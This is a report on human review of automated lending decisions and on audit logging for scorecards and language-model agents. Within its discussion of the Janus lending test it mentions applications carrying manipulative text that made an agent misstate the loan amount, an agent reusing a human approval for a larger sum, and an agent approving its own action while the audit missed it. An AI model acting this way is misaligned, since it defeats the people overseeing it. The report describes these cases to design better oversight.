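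The decision must also be easy for the reviewer to check. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than working it out. A list of factor weights doesn't make checking easier, because a reviewer can't verify a weight from a payslip. Each factor on the screen should link to the document its value came from.

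Showing uncertainty also has limits. A language model that expresses doubt in the first person ("I'm not certain, but…") can lower people's reliance on its answers, according to *Is That Clear?* (2026). That helps only if the model expresses more doubt when it is wrong. The doctors who accepted 26% of wrong diagnoses were shown a confidence figure every time.

Reviewers may dislike these measures. Asking people why the AI might be wrong reduces over-reliance, but *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that people often found the most effective designs frustrating or cumbersome. *Who Does What?* (2026) reports that some research found forcing functions made automation bias worse, and gives alert fatigue among doctors as an example. A bank should drop any warning that reviewers routinely dismiss and has never led to a correction.

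### Making it as easy to disagree as to agree

In many systems a reviewer can agree with one click but has to write a justification to override. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of this kind of imbalance by having 2,784 people check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. When participants also had to correct the figures they flagged as wrong, they made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong figures.

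Requiring reviewers to give a written reason when they agree with the automated decision reduces that imbalance. If 97% of reviews end in agreement and each reason takes two minutes, this adds about 1,450 hours of work a year at the invented bank, roughly one full-time reviewer. The objection is that reviewers who have to write a reason nearly 90 times a week will soon start pasting it. The bank can reduce this by asking for one line that cites a fact from the documents. It needs accurate reasons for refusals anyway, to include in the notice.

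#### Authority and a second reader

Reviewers should be able to change decisions themselves, up to a set loan size, and to put a file on hold while they ask for a document. Formal authority may not be enough. In interviews and workshops that followed an experiment by Gaudeul and colleagues, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. The participants also asked for better guidance on when to override. Only 13 people took part, but the request is reasonable. The bank can list when it expects an override, such as when an input is wrong or the model doesn't use a relevant fact.

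A second reader can catch bad overrides. At a 3% override rate, there would be 1,350 overrides a year, and rereading them would take 450 hours. Reviewers may override less often if they have to prepare a case for a colleague each time, so the software should pass the file on automatically. It should also send the second reader an equal number of files in which the first reviewer agreed with the automated decision, and hide the first reviewer's conclusion until the second reader has formed a view. This doubles the rereading time to 900 hours, which is still less than one reviewer's working year. If the two disagree, a named senior officer decides.

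The bank has so few overrides that a second reader can check them in both directions. Credit managers would naturally want this check when a reviewer changes a refusal to an approval, because bad loans cost the most. *Unequal Uncertainty* considers changes from approval to refusal the most troubling for discrimination, and changes from refusal to approval the most likely to help under-represented applicants.

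#### Time, pay and training

Capping the number of files a reviewer handles each day works better than setting a minimum time per file. A minimum is easy to impose, but a reviewer can meet it by opening the file and waiting. With six hours a day for reading and files averaging 20 minutes each, the cap would be 18 files, and a manager who wants more reviewed has to hire someone or openly shorten the review. The cap should still let reviewers finish a simple file in ten minutes and spend the other ten on a hard one.

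Performance bonuses for accuracy had no consistent effect in the experiment by Beck and colleagues. The case for removing bad incentives is stronger. The Chinese loan officers described earlier made worse decisions when they trailed their colleagues in approvals, so neither approvals nor speed should count towards a reviewer's pay.

Beck and colleagues found that attitude towards AI predicted performance better than demographic factors did. Sceptics caught more errors and were more accurate overall, while enthusiasts accepted too much of the AI's output. The participants were online workers, not credit staff. It would be hard to hire for scepticism, but training can try to produce some of it by having new reviewers work through real files that the system got wrong.

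### What reviewers learn from past loans, and what they can't

Reviewers also need to know how their decisions turned out. Suppose a reviewer turns 100 refusals into approvals, and nine of the borrowers default. The bank can report this to the reviewer a year or two later. It should also give the expected number of defaults, since nine may be acceptable if the loans were priced on the assumption of ten.

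Suppose a reviewer turns 100 approvals into refusals, and 90 of those applicants would have repaid. The bank never lent to those 90, so it has no repayment records to show him that refusing them was a mistake. He learns only about mistaken approvals, so he will tend to become too cautious.

Some refused applicants will borrow elsewhere, and where the law allows, the bank can look at how those loans performed. But the other lender may have charged a different rate or lent less, and the bank still can't tell how people who found no loan would have repaid. It is also worth telling the reviewer when an applicant's objection succeeds.

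Many participants in Srinivasan and Thomason's experiments trusted the AI too much or too little, even though they learned the right answer within seconds. Loan reviewers wait a year to learn whether approved applicants repay, and never learn whether declined applicants would have, so their trust in the system may match its accuracy even less closely.

### Telling careful review from empty review

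Suppose two banks each review 1,000 files and override 30 recommendations, a rate of 3%.

| | Bank A | Bank B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 35 | 150 |
| Wrong ones that reviewers corrected | 28 | 15 |
| Right ones that reviewers spoiled | 2 | 15 |
| Overrides | 30 | 30 |
| Errors left after review | 9 | 150 |

A monthly report on override rates would not distinguish a bank with a good model and attentive reviewers from a bank with a poor model whose reviewers introduce as many errors as they correct. At the second bank, review does not reduce the total number of errors.

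It is hard to prove that reviewers defer too much to automated recommendations when nobody knows what the right decision was. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) concludes that expert testimony appears to be the only workable proof for now. A bank can get better evidence from seeded cases, which are test files it adds to the review queue with recommendations it knows are wrong.

To make a test file, the bank copies an old file, changes the identifying details and plants a fault that a reviewer could find by reading the documents. The fault must be large enough to make the recommendation wrong. For example, the form might state rent of $1,100 while the affordability calculation uses $0, the fault that Commonwealth Bank missed for four years. Reviewers should know that the bank runs such tests but not which files are tests, and the software must stop a test file before it triggers a notice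 or payment.

If reviewers catch 60 of 200 seeded cases, the catch rate is 30%. The 95% interval is

0.30 ± 1.96 × √(0.30 × 0.70 / 200)

or roughly 24% to 36%. Even at the top of that range, nearly two-thirds of the planted errors got through. The bank should count a case as caught only if the reviewer found the planted fault, since he may have overridden for some unrelated reason.

The average can also hide differences between types of error. Reviewers might catch the error in 50 of 100 files where two documents contradict each other, but in only 10 of 100 where finding it requires redoing a calculation. That would be a reason to have software redo the calculations rather than telling reviewers to be more careful. Results for individuals are much less certain. With ten reviewers, each gets about 20 seeded cases a year, and someone who catches six could have a true catch rate anywhere from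 about 15% to 50%.

Two hundred cases take only 67 hours to review. They make up one file in 225, which is rare enough that reviewers are unlikely to become unusually alert. They don't measure how often reviewers wrongly override good recommendations, so someone who overrode everything would score well on them. The second readers' findings provide that measure.

Seeded cases also work only where there is a right answer. They can test whether reviewers notice a wrong rent figure, but not whether reviewers properly weigh a borrower's hardship against the bank's risk.

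#### Warning signs between tests

Decision times are the quickest thing to check. If a reviewer finishes a file with 30 pages of statements in 50 seconds, he hasn't read them. A cluster of decisions just after a minimum time expires suggests that reviewers are just waiting for the time to pass. An experienced reviewer may need only a few minutes for a simple file, so fast decisions aren't always careless. It is more worrying if a reviewer spends the same time on every file.

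Copied reasons are another sign. The bank can count how many reasons for agreeing are identical or merely repeat the factors on the screen. But a reviewer can use a language model to produce 40 differently worded reasons without opening a document, so a better check is whether a reason cites something that appears only in the source documents.

Suppose a reviewer's provisional view differs from the system's recommendation in 120 of 1,000 files, and he then adopts the recommendation in 118 of them. He may be deferring to the system, or the system may be better than he is. A second reader can review 30 of those files to find out which. If the reviewer's provisional view never differs from the recommendation, he may have found a way to see it early.

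### The applicant with 190 points

In this procedure, the reviewer first reads the applicant's documents without knowing her score. Suppose her payslip shows a contract that ends in two months, and her card statement shows that she owes $900 on a $3,000 limit. His provisional view is that he needs more information about whether the contract will be renewed.

He then sees the recommendation to refuse, with 190 points against a cutoff of 200, and only 40 points for her use of credit lines. He also sees a warning that the credit report has no limit for her card and that the software used her highest balance, $1,000, instead. He enters the true limit, which he has just read, and the system recalculates her utilisation as 30% instead of 90%. If she now gets 55 points for that factor, her total rises to 205 and the recommendation changes to approval.

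The contract is still a problem, and the score has never included it. If her employer confirms a renewal, the reviewer approves the loan and writes down why. If not, he may decide to refuse, which is now an override of an approval and goes to a second reader. The notice would then give her employment as the reason and wouldn't mention her card balances. Waiting for the employer's letter uses up some of the 30 days the bank has to answer her, so he asks for it on the day he reads the file.

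If the score had come first, the same reviewer would have seen a refusal based on card balances. The contract would have looked like another reason to agree with the refusal, and he would have had little cause to check her limit.

### A credit memorandum drafted by a language model

The procedure is harder to apply to company loans, because the agent's main job is to read the documents so that the credit officer doesn't have to. An officer who must read 300 pages before opening the draft gains little from it. But if he reads only the draft, he may never learn about a lawsuit that it leaves out.

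A compromise is to hold back only part of the draft. The officer first gets the agent's tables of figures, each linked to its page in the accounts, while the narrative and the proposed rating stay hidden. He reads the cash flow statement and the notes on debt himself, then writes down how the company will repay, what could stop it and what rating he expects before he opens the rest. If this takes 90 minutes, it uses some of the time the draft was meant to save, which seems reasonable for a facility of several million dollars but not for a small overdraft.

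When the officer reads the narrative, he should check every figure that the conclusion depends on, and a few others at random. *Bias in the Loop* studied a similar task, checking numbers taken from company reports. It suggests that the officer should be able to correct a wrong figure by clicking on it, because he may let the error stand if he has to fill in a form.

The reviewer might also ask the model for the case against the loan. This can point him to risks he had not considered, but a persuasive answer isn't evidence against the loan. The experiments in *Who Does What?* indicated that language models write explanations of similar quality for opposite decisions, often in much the same words.

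Some bank designs have other agents check the draft before the officer sees it. Visible inconsistencies reduced reliance on wrong answers, so if these agents remove contradictions without telling the officer, they may remove what would have made him suspicious. The checking agents should list the contradictions they find and leave them for the officer to resolve.

He then writes the judgement section himself, explaining why the bank should lend this amount on these terms and what would change his mind. The Legal 500 warns that a credit committee or an examiner may give little weight to a memorandum that reads like a machine's summary, "accurate but uninflected". It adds that someone will eventually ask what the AI reviewed, ignored and assumed. A bank can record most of that when the agent runs.

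Counting the officer's edits gives a rough idea of how closely he read. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of a similar task in medicine, where clinicians check replies to patients drafted by language models. In real-world pilots, clinicians nearly always had to edit the drafts before sending them. A credit officer who changes nothing in 50 memoranda should therefore attract attention. But the total number of edits means little, because 30 changes of wording may matter less than one corrected debt figure. The bank should count changes to figures, ratings and loan conditions separately from changes of style.

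A bank may write too few large memoranda to plant errors in 200 of them a year. With only 20, a catch rate of 30% would be too uncertain to compare with the previous year's. Misstating a debt or omitting a breach of a loan condition in a few drafts is still worthwhile, because an officer who misses the error can go through the file the next day and see where he stopped reading.

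## Recording the basis of a recommendation as it is made

An officer can review a loan file and see where he stopped reading only if the file still holds the material he had at the time. A file can easily contain the documents and the outcome but no record of what happened in between.

A usable decision record contains the data and rules behind the recommendation, and what the reviewer did with it. The bank should write each entry before the step it describes takes effect, and store the entries so that any later changes can be detected. This is fairly simple for a scorecard but harder for software agents, whose logs often can't be traced to a particular decision.

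### The record for the 190-point applicant

Suppose the applicant's employer tells the bank that it won't renew her contract, and the reviewer refuses the loan. The record of the decision might look like this.

| Field | Entry | Why it is there |
|---|---|---|
| Application | Form and payslip received 3 March, 10:02; $8,000 over three years | Fixes what she asked for and what she told the bank |
| Bureau report | Full copy, retrieved 3 March, 10:03; card balance $900, highest balance $1,000, no limit | The bureau's data may be different next month |
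| Input values as read | Utilisation 90%, plus the values of the other three factors | Shows what the scorecard worked with, errors included |
| Versions | Scorecard 4.2; input software 7.1 | A change to either can change the score |
| Policy rules | Rule set 17; no recent bankruptcy; cutoff 200; band 180–220 | Explains why 190 meant refusal and a referral |
| Score and recommendation | 40 + 45 + 55 + 50 = 190; refuse | Separates the system's view from the bank's decision |
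| Reasons and method | Use of existing credit lines, 15 points below the average applicant; average-comparison method, version 2 | Another method can produce a different reason |
| What the reviewer saw | Documents from 11:05; score, factors and missing-limit warning from 11:17 | Shows whether he could have noticed the error |
| What he did | 3 March, 11:19: entered the $3,000 limit from her card statement; score now 205, recommendation now approval. 12 March: refused | Shows the correction and the override |
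| What he wrote | Before the score: "Contract ends 2 May. Renewal?" With the refusal: "Employer will not renew." | Supplies the reason for the notice |
| Second reader | 13 March: also refused, without seeing the first conclusion | Shows that the check was independent |
| Notice | Copy of the letter sent 13 March; reason given: temporary employment | Lets the bank compare the letter with the reasons above |

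A reviewer needs stored copies of both the bureau report and the values the scorecard read, because the 90% does not appear in the report and cannot be traced to the missing limit without it.

The input software needs its own version number for a similar reason. If a developer fixes the missing-limit fault in April, the scorecard will still be version 4.2, but the same report will no longer produce 190.

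The bank should also store the screen as the reviewer saw it. Otherwise, if the bank adds the missing-limit warning in June, an examiner who opens an older file in July might assume that the reviewer ignored the warning.

The bank adds the 11:19 correction to the applicant's record and keeps the original entry, so the record contains both 190 and 205. *Distance from the Truth* (2026), which deals with lenders' checks on merchants, recommends keeping the original source response and decision and adding the corrected evidence, the reason for the correction and the new outcome. If the bank overwrote the first score, it would lose the evidence that its software had a fault and the chance to look for other applicants whose limits were missing.

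Each reason should also point to the item that supports it, in this case the payslip and the employer's letter. *Pramana* (2026) proposes a format in which every reason in a refusal notice carries a source claim that the applicant or an examiner can recheck by running a small program. It presents the format partly as a way to comply with Circular 2023-03, which the CFPB had already withdrawn. Such a check can confirm that the contract ends on 2 May, but not that the reviewer refused because of it.

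### Writing the entry before the money moves

Suppose instead that the employer had renewed the contract and the bank had approved the loan. If the bank's software pays out the $8,000 before writing the entry, a crash between the two steps leaves a payment with no record of who approved it. If it writes the entry first, a crash leaves an approval without a payment, which the software can find and deal with when it restarts.

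*Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu, 2026) describes a procedure that writes one entry before each call to outside software and another when the answer comes back. After a crash, an opening entry without a closing one shows where the work stopped. The procedure also checks that the record is complete before an outcome becomes final, and sends the case to a person if anything is missing. A lender could similarly hold back a refusal notice until the record contains the reason given in the notice.

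*Janus* (Arslan, 2026) presents an open-source system that records the decision permitting an agent's action in permanent storage before the action goes ahead. To test how well this ordering survives real crashes, Arslan deliberately killed the coordinating program at every step of a set of workflows, 144 times in one setup and 81 in another. Each workflow resumed and reached the outcome it would have reached without the interruption. In a separate 72-hour test, the program that writes the log survived 81,033 kills without a damaged record.

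A confirmed entry can still disappear if only one copy exists. When Arslan killed the main process mid-task and switched to the backup, the backup was missing one of the 40 entries that the system had already confirmed. To avoid this, a bank has to wait until a second copy exists before it pays.

Writing first can also cause duplicates. If the payment system crashes halfway through an instruction, it may receive the same instruction again after the restart. It needs a unique number for each payment to recognise the repeat. Janus stores such a number, but the component that connects Janus to outside tools does not pass the number on.

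The extra writing took about 0.15 seconds for each completed application in Arslan's lending test, which hardly matters beside a 20-minute review.

### Making later changes visible

Entries written in the right order are little use if someone can edit them afterwards without being detected. The usual protection is a hash chain. A hash is a short fingerprint that a program calculates from a piece of text, and in a chain each entry's hash depends on the previous entry's hash.

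A toy version is easy to do by hand. Let each fingerprint be the last two digits of

7 × (previous fingerprint) + (new number)

and start from 1.

| Entry | Number stored | Calculation | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| First score | 190 | 7 × 1 + 190 = 197 | 97 |
| Corrected score | 205 | 7 × 97 + 205 = 884 | 84 |
| Decision (0 = refuse) | 0 | 7 × 84 + 0 = 588 | 88 |

Now suppose a manager regrets refusing someone who scored 205, and changes the score in the second entry to 195. The calculation now gives 874, so the fingerprint should be 74, but the log has 84. If he changes that to 74, the third entry should end in 18 (7 × 74 = 518), but the log has 88. He has to recalculate every later fingerprint in the log, including those in other applicants' entries.

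Real systems use fingerprints too long for anyone to find a match by trial and error. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) presents a small open-source library that uses SHA-256, a standard method that produces a 64-character fingerprint. The library's checking program recalculates the chain from the beginning and reports the first entry that doesn't match.

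Anyone who controls the whole log can still recalculate all of it. Janus adds a digital signature that only the holder of a secret key can produce. But the operator holds that key, and Arslan admits that a key holder can write a consistent false history. The bank can reduce this risk by sending the latest fingerprint to an outside party every day. In the toy log, a party that had received 88 on 13 March would notice if the chain later ended in 18. Arslan has designed a feature like this for Janus but has not built it.

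Deleting the most recent entries is easier still, because the first two rows of the toy log are a valid chain without the third. Replaying a plain chain therefore can't confirm that nobody has cut the log short, although Ojewale and colleagues suggest it can. Janus originally had this weakness even with signatures. In Arslan's tests, the checking program caught every removal from the middle of a log but accepted a log with its end missing. The repaired version checks a signed list of the log's parts.

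None of this shows that an entry was true when the software wrote it. The applicant's utilisation of 90% would still be wrong even if the chain was intact and the signature valid. A chain also can't reveal a step that the software never recorded. Guda and colleagues offer a proof that their completeness check works, but the proof assumes that every call to outside software passes through one checkpoint. They say the guarantee fails in practice mainly when calls bypass that checkpoint.

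### What to record for language models and agents

A language model that drafts a credit memorandum has no table of points, so the record has to include whatever shaped the text: the instructions, the documents the software retrieved for the model, the model's exact version and settings, and each tool call. A tool call is a request the model makes to other software, such as one to fetch a company's accounts.

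Recording the response to each tool call is as important as recording the request. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) distinguishes running a tool again on changed data from rerunning the agent on the stored response. If the company restates its debt after the agent reads its accounts in March, the bank can't find out what the agent read by fetching the accounts again in November.

The record should also include the output itself. Arslan's lending test used a cloud model under a label that the provider could reassign to a different version, and Arslan did not record which version produced the outputs. Two runs with the same instructions and settings for reading the applications differed in one output in fifty. A bank that loses a model's written output therefore can't count on regenerating it, though it may be able to recalculate a lost score from a scorecard.

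Some logging tools store only a fingerprint of a text. The library from Ojewale and colleagues does this by default with requests and responses, to protect privacy. A reviewer can use the fingerprint to check that a copy from elsewhere matches the original, but cannot recover the text from it, so someone has to keep the text too.

#### Connecting one agent's work to the next

*Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) describes a hypothetical mortgage application that passes through four agents, one each for credit, income, property value and the final decision. Each agent keeps a thorough log in its own database. The credit agent's entry records a score of 738, debt payments at 32% of income and a recommendation to proceed to income verification. An investigator who reads this entry can't tell whether anyone then verified the income.

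Guda and colleagues met a version of this problem when they deployed agents to run "know your customer" identity and compliance checks for a US consumer credit product. One agent coordinated four others, which verified documents, retrieved bureau data and worked out which further checks applied. About four in five cases finished the same day, whereas the median had been two to three days. However, the tool logs had no case numbers, so the bank could see that an agent had looked up a policy but not for which applicant.

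The team fixed this by requiring the case number on every call and rejecting calls without one. After that, internal auditors could follow any case from its number alone. The team had to modify and retest every existing tool, so it is much less work to require the number from the start.

This is the best practical evidence on recording in the 2026 papers because it comes from a system in use, but outsiders can't check it because the underlying records are confidential. It also concerns agents that handled onboarding checks, not scoring or pricing. The account is unclear in places, too. The agents kept applying an old policy because nobody had yet approved the new version, and the paper describes the approval step as both the cause of that failure and the remedy for it.

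A case number groups the entries but doesn't show which outputs each agent used. Suppose the income agent in the mortgage example finds a lower income, which raises the ratio of debt payments to income from 32% to 41%. All four entries carry the same case number, so nobody can tell which ratio the final agent used unless its entry points to the exact output it read. *Auditable Agents* (2026) notes that current traces rarely contain such links, so investigators have to infer them.

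#### Steps that disappear

*Auditable Agents* also gives the example of an agent that tries to send an email, runs into a policy check, rewrites the message and gets a person's approval on the second attempt. A log that shows only the sent email leaves out the first attempt, the policy check and the approval, which an investigator would want to know about. In lending, the equivalent is an agent that proposes a rating three times before one passes the bank's rules.

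In *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies*, Sterling (2026) describes a system in which agents can only propose changes. A single program accepts or declines each proposal and writes exactly one entry for it, including the rule that blocked it if it was declined. Sterling built the system for medical billing and reports of security flaws, but it would also suit a credit file that several agents edit at once.

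Applicants can drop out before a case opens, and a lender whose records begin only then can't see how many people it turned away like this or who they were. In the system that Guda and colleagues describe, about one applicant in nine dropped out at intake because the automated route required a second working contact channel, such as an email address, and they didn't have one.

### Logs built for developers, and records held by vendors

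Most software already produces logs, but developers design them for finding faults rather than recording decisions. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) observes that a tool history may show that an agent sent a message but not which request authorised the recipient or which policy allowed it. Keeping more of the same log doesn't help if nobody recorded that authority. The level of detail also matters. The survey *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) considers events for a whole run insufficient and looks for a record of each call.

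Default logging settings can leave out the most important content, which is the text that goes into and comes out of the model. Many developers log what their software does by following conventions from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project. An earlier version of its convention for generative AI, *gen ai events*, said that tools should not capture user input or model output by default, because the text may be sensitive and very long. The later *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events* says that tools "MAY" capture user inputs. Both rules are reasonable for general software, but a bank that turns on standard logging without checking the settings may find two years later that it recorded the time of every call but did not save the text.

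Several companies may hold parts of the same record. Ojewale and colleagues imagine a bank whose mortgage assistant, built on an outside provider's model, recommends an unsuitable product. The bank then has to search experiment trackers, configuration files and emails to find out which model version and instructions were in use and who had approved them. They propose a common log that records approvals and exceptions alongside other events, each with an owner and a reason. A vendor that won't share its raw log can give the bank a signed reference to an entry and a few non-sensitive fields, such as the model version.

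That helps only while the vendor keeps the entry, so the contract should require the vendor to keep it for at least as long as the bank must keep its own file. The proposed format is also better suited to recording the history of a system than a single loan. Its standard fields identify the model, the dataset and the deployment, but not the applicant, so a lender would have to add a case number. Ojewale and colleagues call their library a proof of concept and report no trial of it with auditors.

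Formal standards may eventually make vendors' logs easier to combine. ISO, the international standards body, lists ISO/IEC 24970, a general standard on logging in AI systems, as under publication.

### A test on fifty loan applications

Of these papers, Arslan's evaluation of Janus comes closest to testing recording in lending. Arslan wrote fifty applications to an imaginary consumer lender. Twenty were ordinary, twelve asked for more than the lender's €5,000 limit, ten contained text meant to manipulate the model, and eight were malformed. One language-model agent extracted the details and another recommended whether to approve the application. Each application then went through two systems that used the same model outputs: Janus, and a plain agent that paid whenever the model recommended approval.

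| Where the €5,000 limit appeared | Over-limit loans the model approved | Paid by the plain agent | Paid with Janus |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the model's instructions | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only in the lender's policy, with the currency unit missing | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Only in the lender's policy, with the unit stated | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Model replaced by a program that approves everything (two runs) | 20 and 21 | 20 and 21 | 0 |

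The last column is weak evidence about recording, because a short program produced those results by comparing each amount with the limit and refusing anything above it. Arslan concedes that the plain agent would also have paid none of these loans if it had used the same rule. Janus added a log from which an auditor could recompute the decisions without calling the model. In the three runs with the real model, all 501 decisions that required a check came out the same when recomputed.

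The missing currency unit is more useful for deciding what to record. The sentence Arslan removed about the limit was also the model's only indication that amounts were in cents. Without it, the model approved six of the 20 ordinary applications, down from all 20, mostly because it read cents as euros. With the unit restored, it approved 18. A record that named the model but not its instructions would show no difference between these runs. Arslan's own log for the first run likewise does not identify what the model was shown.

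The test also produced records that accurately showed the amount assessed, even though it differed from the amount requested. One application asked for €40,000 but contained an instruction to output €4,000. The first agent output €4,000, so every later check assessed a request for that amount. In the two runs that approved everything, Janus paid out four and three loans, respectively, whose recorded amount was lower than the amount requested. A bank could catch such errors by having a person or a separate program compare the extracted amount with the application.

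The sample is too small to show how often a model would approve loans over the limit. The observed rate was six in 20, but Arslan estimates that the true rate could be anywhere from 12% to 54%. Arslan also tested only one model and says that nobody else has deployed Janus. Janus could record a refusal but could not itself stop a payment, so in this test the agent's software had to cooperate.

#### An approval that moved to another amount

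While preparing the test, Arslan found a serious fault in Janus, which had already passed all its own checks. The system tied a person's approval to an attempt at a step rather than to what the person had approved. An agent could ask for approval of 100, change the amount to 1,000,000 while it waited, and use the approval for the larger sum. The audit accepted the result because each entry was valid by itself. Arslan repaired the fault, then found five other ways to exploit it. Later, an outside reviewer got an agent to approve its own action in place of the required person, and the audit missed that too.

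The same thing can happen in a credit department without any misbehaviour. An officer approves a memorandum for a $2 million facility on Monday, and on Tuesday an agent updates the draft, changing the amount to $2.4 million. The record should hold a fingerprint of the exact version the officer approved, and the approval should lapse if that version changes. Similarly, under EU payment rules, which Arslan cites, a change to the amount or the payee cancels the customer's authorisation.

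Another fault was that Janus had the checking programs in its sample lending application approve payments without giving them the amount, so the programs had been written to approve every payment. A loan officer whose screen leaves out the amount is in the same position, and his approval looks the same in the log as one made with the amount visible, unless the bank also stores what was on the screen.

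## Reconstructing the basis of a recommendation afterwards

If a bank has no record of an input, the model version or what the reviewer saw on screen, someone may have to reconstruct it later. How much they can reconstruct depends on which records survive and on whether the system was a scorecard or a language model.

Even a bank with good records sometimes has to reconstruct the basis of a recommendation, because some questions are about hypothetical cases that were never logged, such as whether the applicant would have got the loan with a lower card balance.

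### Four grades of reconstruction

Suppose an examiner asks in November why the bank refused the applicant in March. This time, her 40 points for use of credit lines were correct, and the reviewer simply agreed with the recommendation to refuse her with a score of 190. The bank has four ways to find out what happened, listed from strongest to weakest.

| Method | What must have survived | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
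|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | Her input values, the scorecard, the rules and the cutoff | That this scorecard, with these inputs, gives 190 and a refusal | What the reviewer thought; whether the inputs were true |
| Stored model on re-fetched data | The scorecard and rules, and a source that still has data on her | How the March system would treat her today | What it did in March |
| Similar decisions | Inputs and outcomes for many other applicants from the same weeks | The rules and cutoff the bank probably applied | Whether her case followed the pattern |
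| Asking the staff | People who were there and remember | Usual practice, and sometimes a reason nobody wrote down | Whatever they have forgotten or would rather not say |

*Proof of Execution* (2026), which proposes a way to verify what agents did, sorts what a replay depends on into three classes. The bank can rerun a fixed calculation, such as adding up four point values. For data that change, such as a credit bureau report, it needs a saved copy. It cannot replay anything variable that nobody recorded, such as a phone call to the applicant's employer.

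Similar decisions are better evidence of the rule a system applied than of why one applicant was refused. Suppose the bank has lost the cutoff for March, but its files show that the system recommended refusal for all 240 applicants who scored 195 to 199 and approval for all 260 who scored 200 to 204. The cutoff was almost certainly 200. If the bank has instead lost an applicant's data, it might find that it refused 285 of 300 people with similar incomes and debts. That makes her refusal unsurprising, but the reason for it may have been something the others didn't share, such as a recent bankruptcy. The bank also can't base a notice on this comparison, because a notice has to give the factors that the bank actually considered in her case.

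Each of the bank's ten reviewers handles about 4,500 files a year, so by November the one who refused her has seen some 3,000 more. If asked why he refused her, he will probably read her file and describe what he usually does. That can still be useful, for instance if he recalls that everyone was dismissing a certain warning in March because it was usually false. The bank should talk to him before showing him any rerun, or he may explain a score he never saw. Written notes don't always help. Guda and colleagues describe a lender whose reviewers, before it introduced agents, worked across several systems and left unstructured notes. The lender could reconstruct the reasons from those notes in some cases but not in others.

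### A refusal at 190 that now scores 205

After the refusal, the applicant disputes a late payment on her credit report, and the bureau agrees that she had paid on time. The correction raises her payment-record points from 45 to 60. In November an analyst fetches a new report, runs it through the stored scorecard and gets

40 + 60 + 55 + 50 = 205

which is above the cutoff. He concludes that the system recommended approval and the reviewer overrode it. He then goes looking for the reason for an override that never happened. If the notice named her payment record, he may also decide that the notice was false, although it accurately described the data the bank had used.

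Rerunning an application on today's data can also make a wrong decision look sound, which is harder to spot than the opposite mistake. Suppose a software fault caused a wrongful refusal in March, and the applicant has since fallen behind on a loan elsewhere. The rerun recommends refusal again, so nobody finds the fault.

The total alone doesn't show what changed. In the earlier version of this case, correcting a missing card limit also raised the applicant's score from 190 to 205. If the bank kept only her total from March, it can't tell whether the bureau had reported a late payment incorrectly or the bank's own software had misread her card limit. With the four separate point values, it could tell which error had occurred.

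A replay on the stored inputs correctly returns 190, even though everyone now knows that the late payment was a mistake. As *Proof of Execution* explains, a faithful replay is consistent with the recorded circumstances but doesn't show that they still hold. The 205 is still useful because it suggests that she might qualify if she applied again. The bank should run both and label each with the date of its data.

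### Models and calculations that change

The bank may also have retrained its scorecard since March. Suppose the new one gives the applicant seven more points for her length of credit history.

| | Data from March | Today's data |
|---|---|---|
| March scorecard | 190 | 205 |
| Retrained scorecard | 197 | 212 |

Only the score of 190 applies to the refusal. The other scores help explain why a rerun gives a different result, because scores in the same row differ only in the data used, and scores in the same column differ only in the scorecard. A bank that overwrote the old scorecard can produce only the bottom row. If it also kept no data from March, it can produce only the 212, and can't tell how much of the 22-point difference came from the new data and how much from the new scorecard.

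The software that calculates the inputs can change too. If the bank used to count late payments over 24 months and now counts them over 12, a late payment from 14 months ago drops out, even though the report and scorecard are the same. The inputs also depend on the date if the software measures credit history up to "today". A replay in November would count eight more months of history than the original run in March, so it has to run with the clock set back to 3 March.

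A bank that uses a hosted model, which runs on a vendor's computers, may be unable to rerun it later. *LLM Output Drift* (Khatchadourian and Franco, 2025) mentions that Google withdrew its Gemma model from one of its hosted services in November 2025. Gemma is an open-weight model, which anyone can download, so a bank with its own copy could have kept running it. A bank that relies on a closed model cannot do this once the vendor retires it.

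The vendor can also change how a model runs without changing its name. Khatchadourian and Franco cite Anthropic's September 2025 report that a software fault had caused odd outputs from Claude, but only when its servers handled certain numbers of requests together. The name in a log may also not identify a version, as in Arslan's lending test. The main tests in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) called a model by an alias for its latest version and did not log which version answered. A separate check on the same day did log the version, and all 2,250 of its requests had gone to the same one. The main tests very probably used that version too, but this is an inference from similar cases.

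### Agent records with no links

If the agents' separate logs share no case number, an investigator has to match entries by time. The invented bank receives 100,000 applications a year, or about 50 per working hour. If queueing delays and clock differences can put two agents' entries for the same application up to two minutes apart in either direction, the investigator has to search a four-minute window, which contains about three applications.

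He can narrow these down by matching incomes or loan amounts. But if the agents used different incomes for the same applicant, which may be what he is investigating, he will find no match or the wrong person.

An empty log is also ambiguous. *Replayable Financial Agents* points out that the agent may have used no tools, or the software may have failed to record its tool calls.

Rerunning the agents can hide the cause of a problem, such as the outdated policy at the lender that Guda and colleagues describe. If the lender updated its policy store and then reran an affected case, the agents would skip the extra checks that the old policy required, and the rerun would not show why the customer had waited.

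### Why a language model may not repeat itself

A setting called temperature controls how randomly a language model chooses each next piece of text. At zero, the model always chooses the most probable piece, so the same input should always produce the same output, but in practice it often doesn't.

The cause is rounding. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with the 1,000, it gets 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008 and rounds that to 1,010. Real computers keep more digits, but a language model does an enormous number of such sums.

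*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, explains why the order varies. A server processes several users' requests in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how it groups the sums. The text of a credit memorandum can therefore depend on how busy the vendor's servers were when it was generated, which the bank has no way of recording.

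Small differences matter when two candidates for the next word are almost tied, because everything the model writes afterwards builds on the word chosen. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which one run put "know" at 49.75% and "have" at 43.91%, while another run of the same question put "have" ahead by 46.65% to 46.64%.

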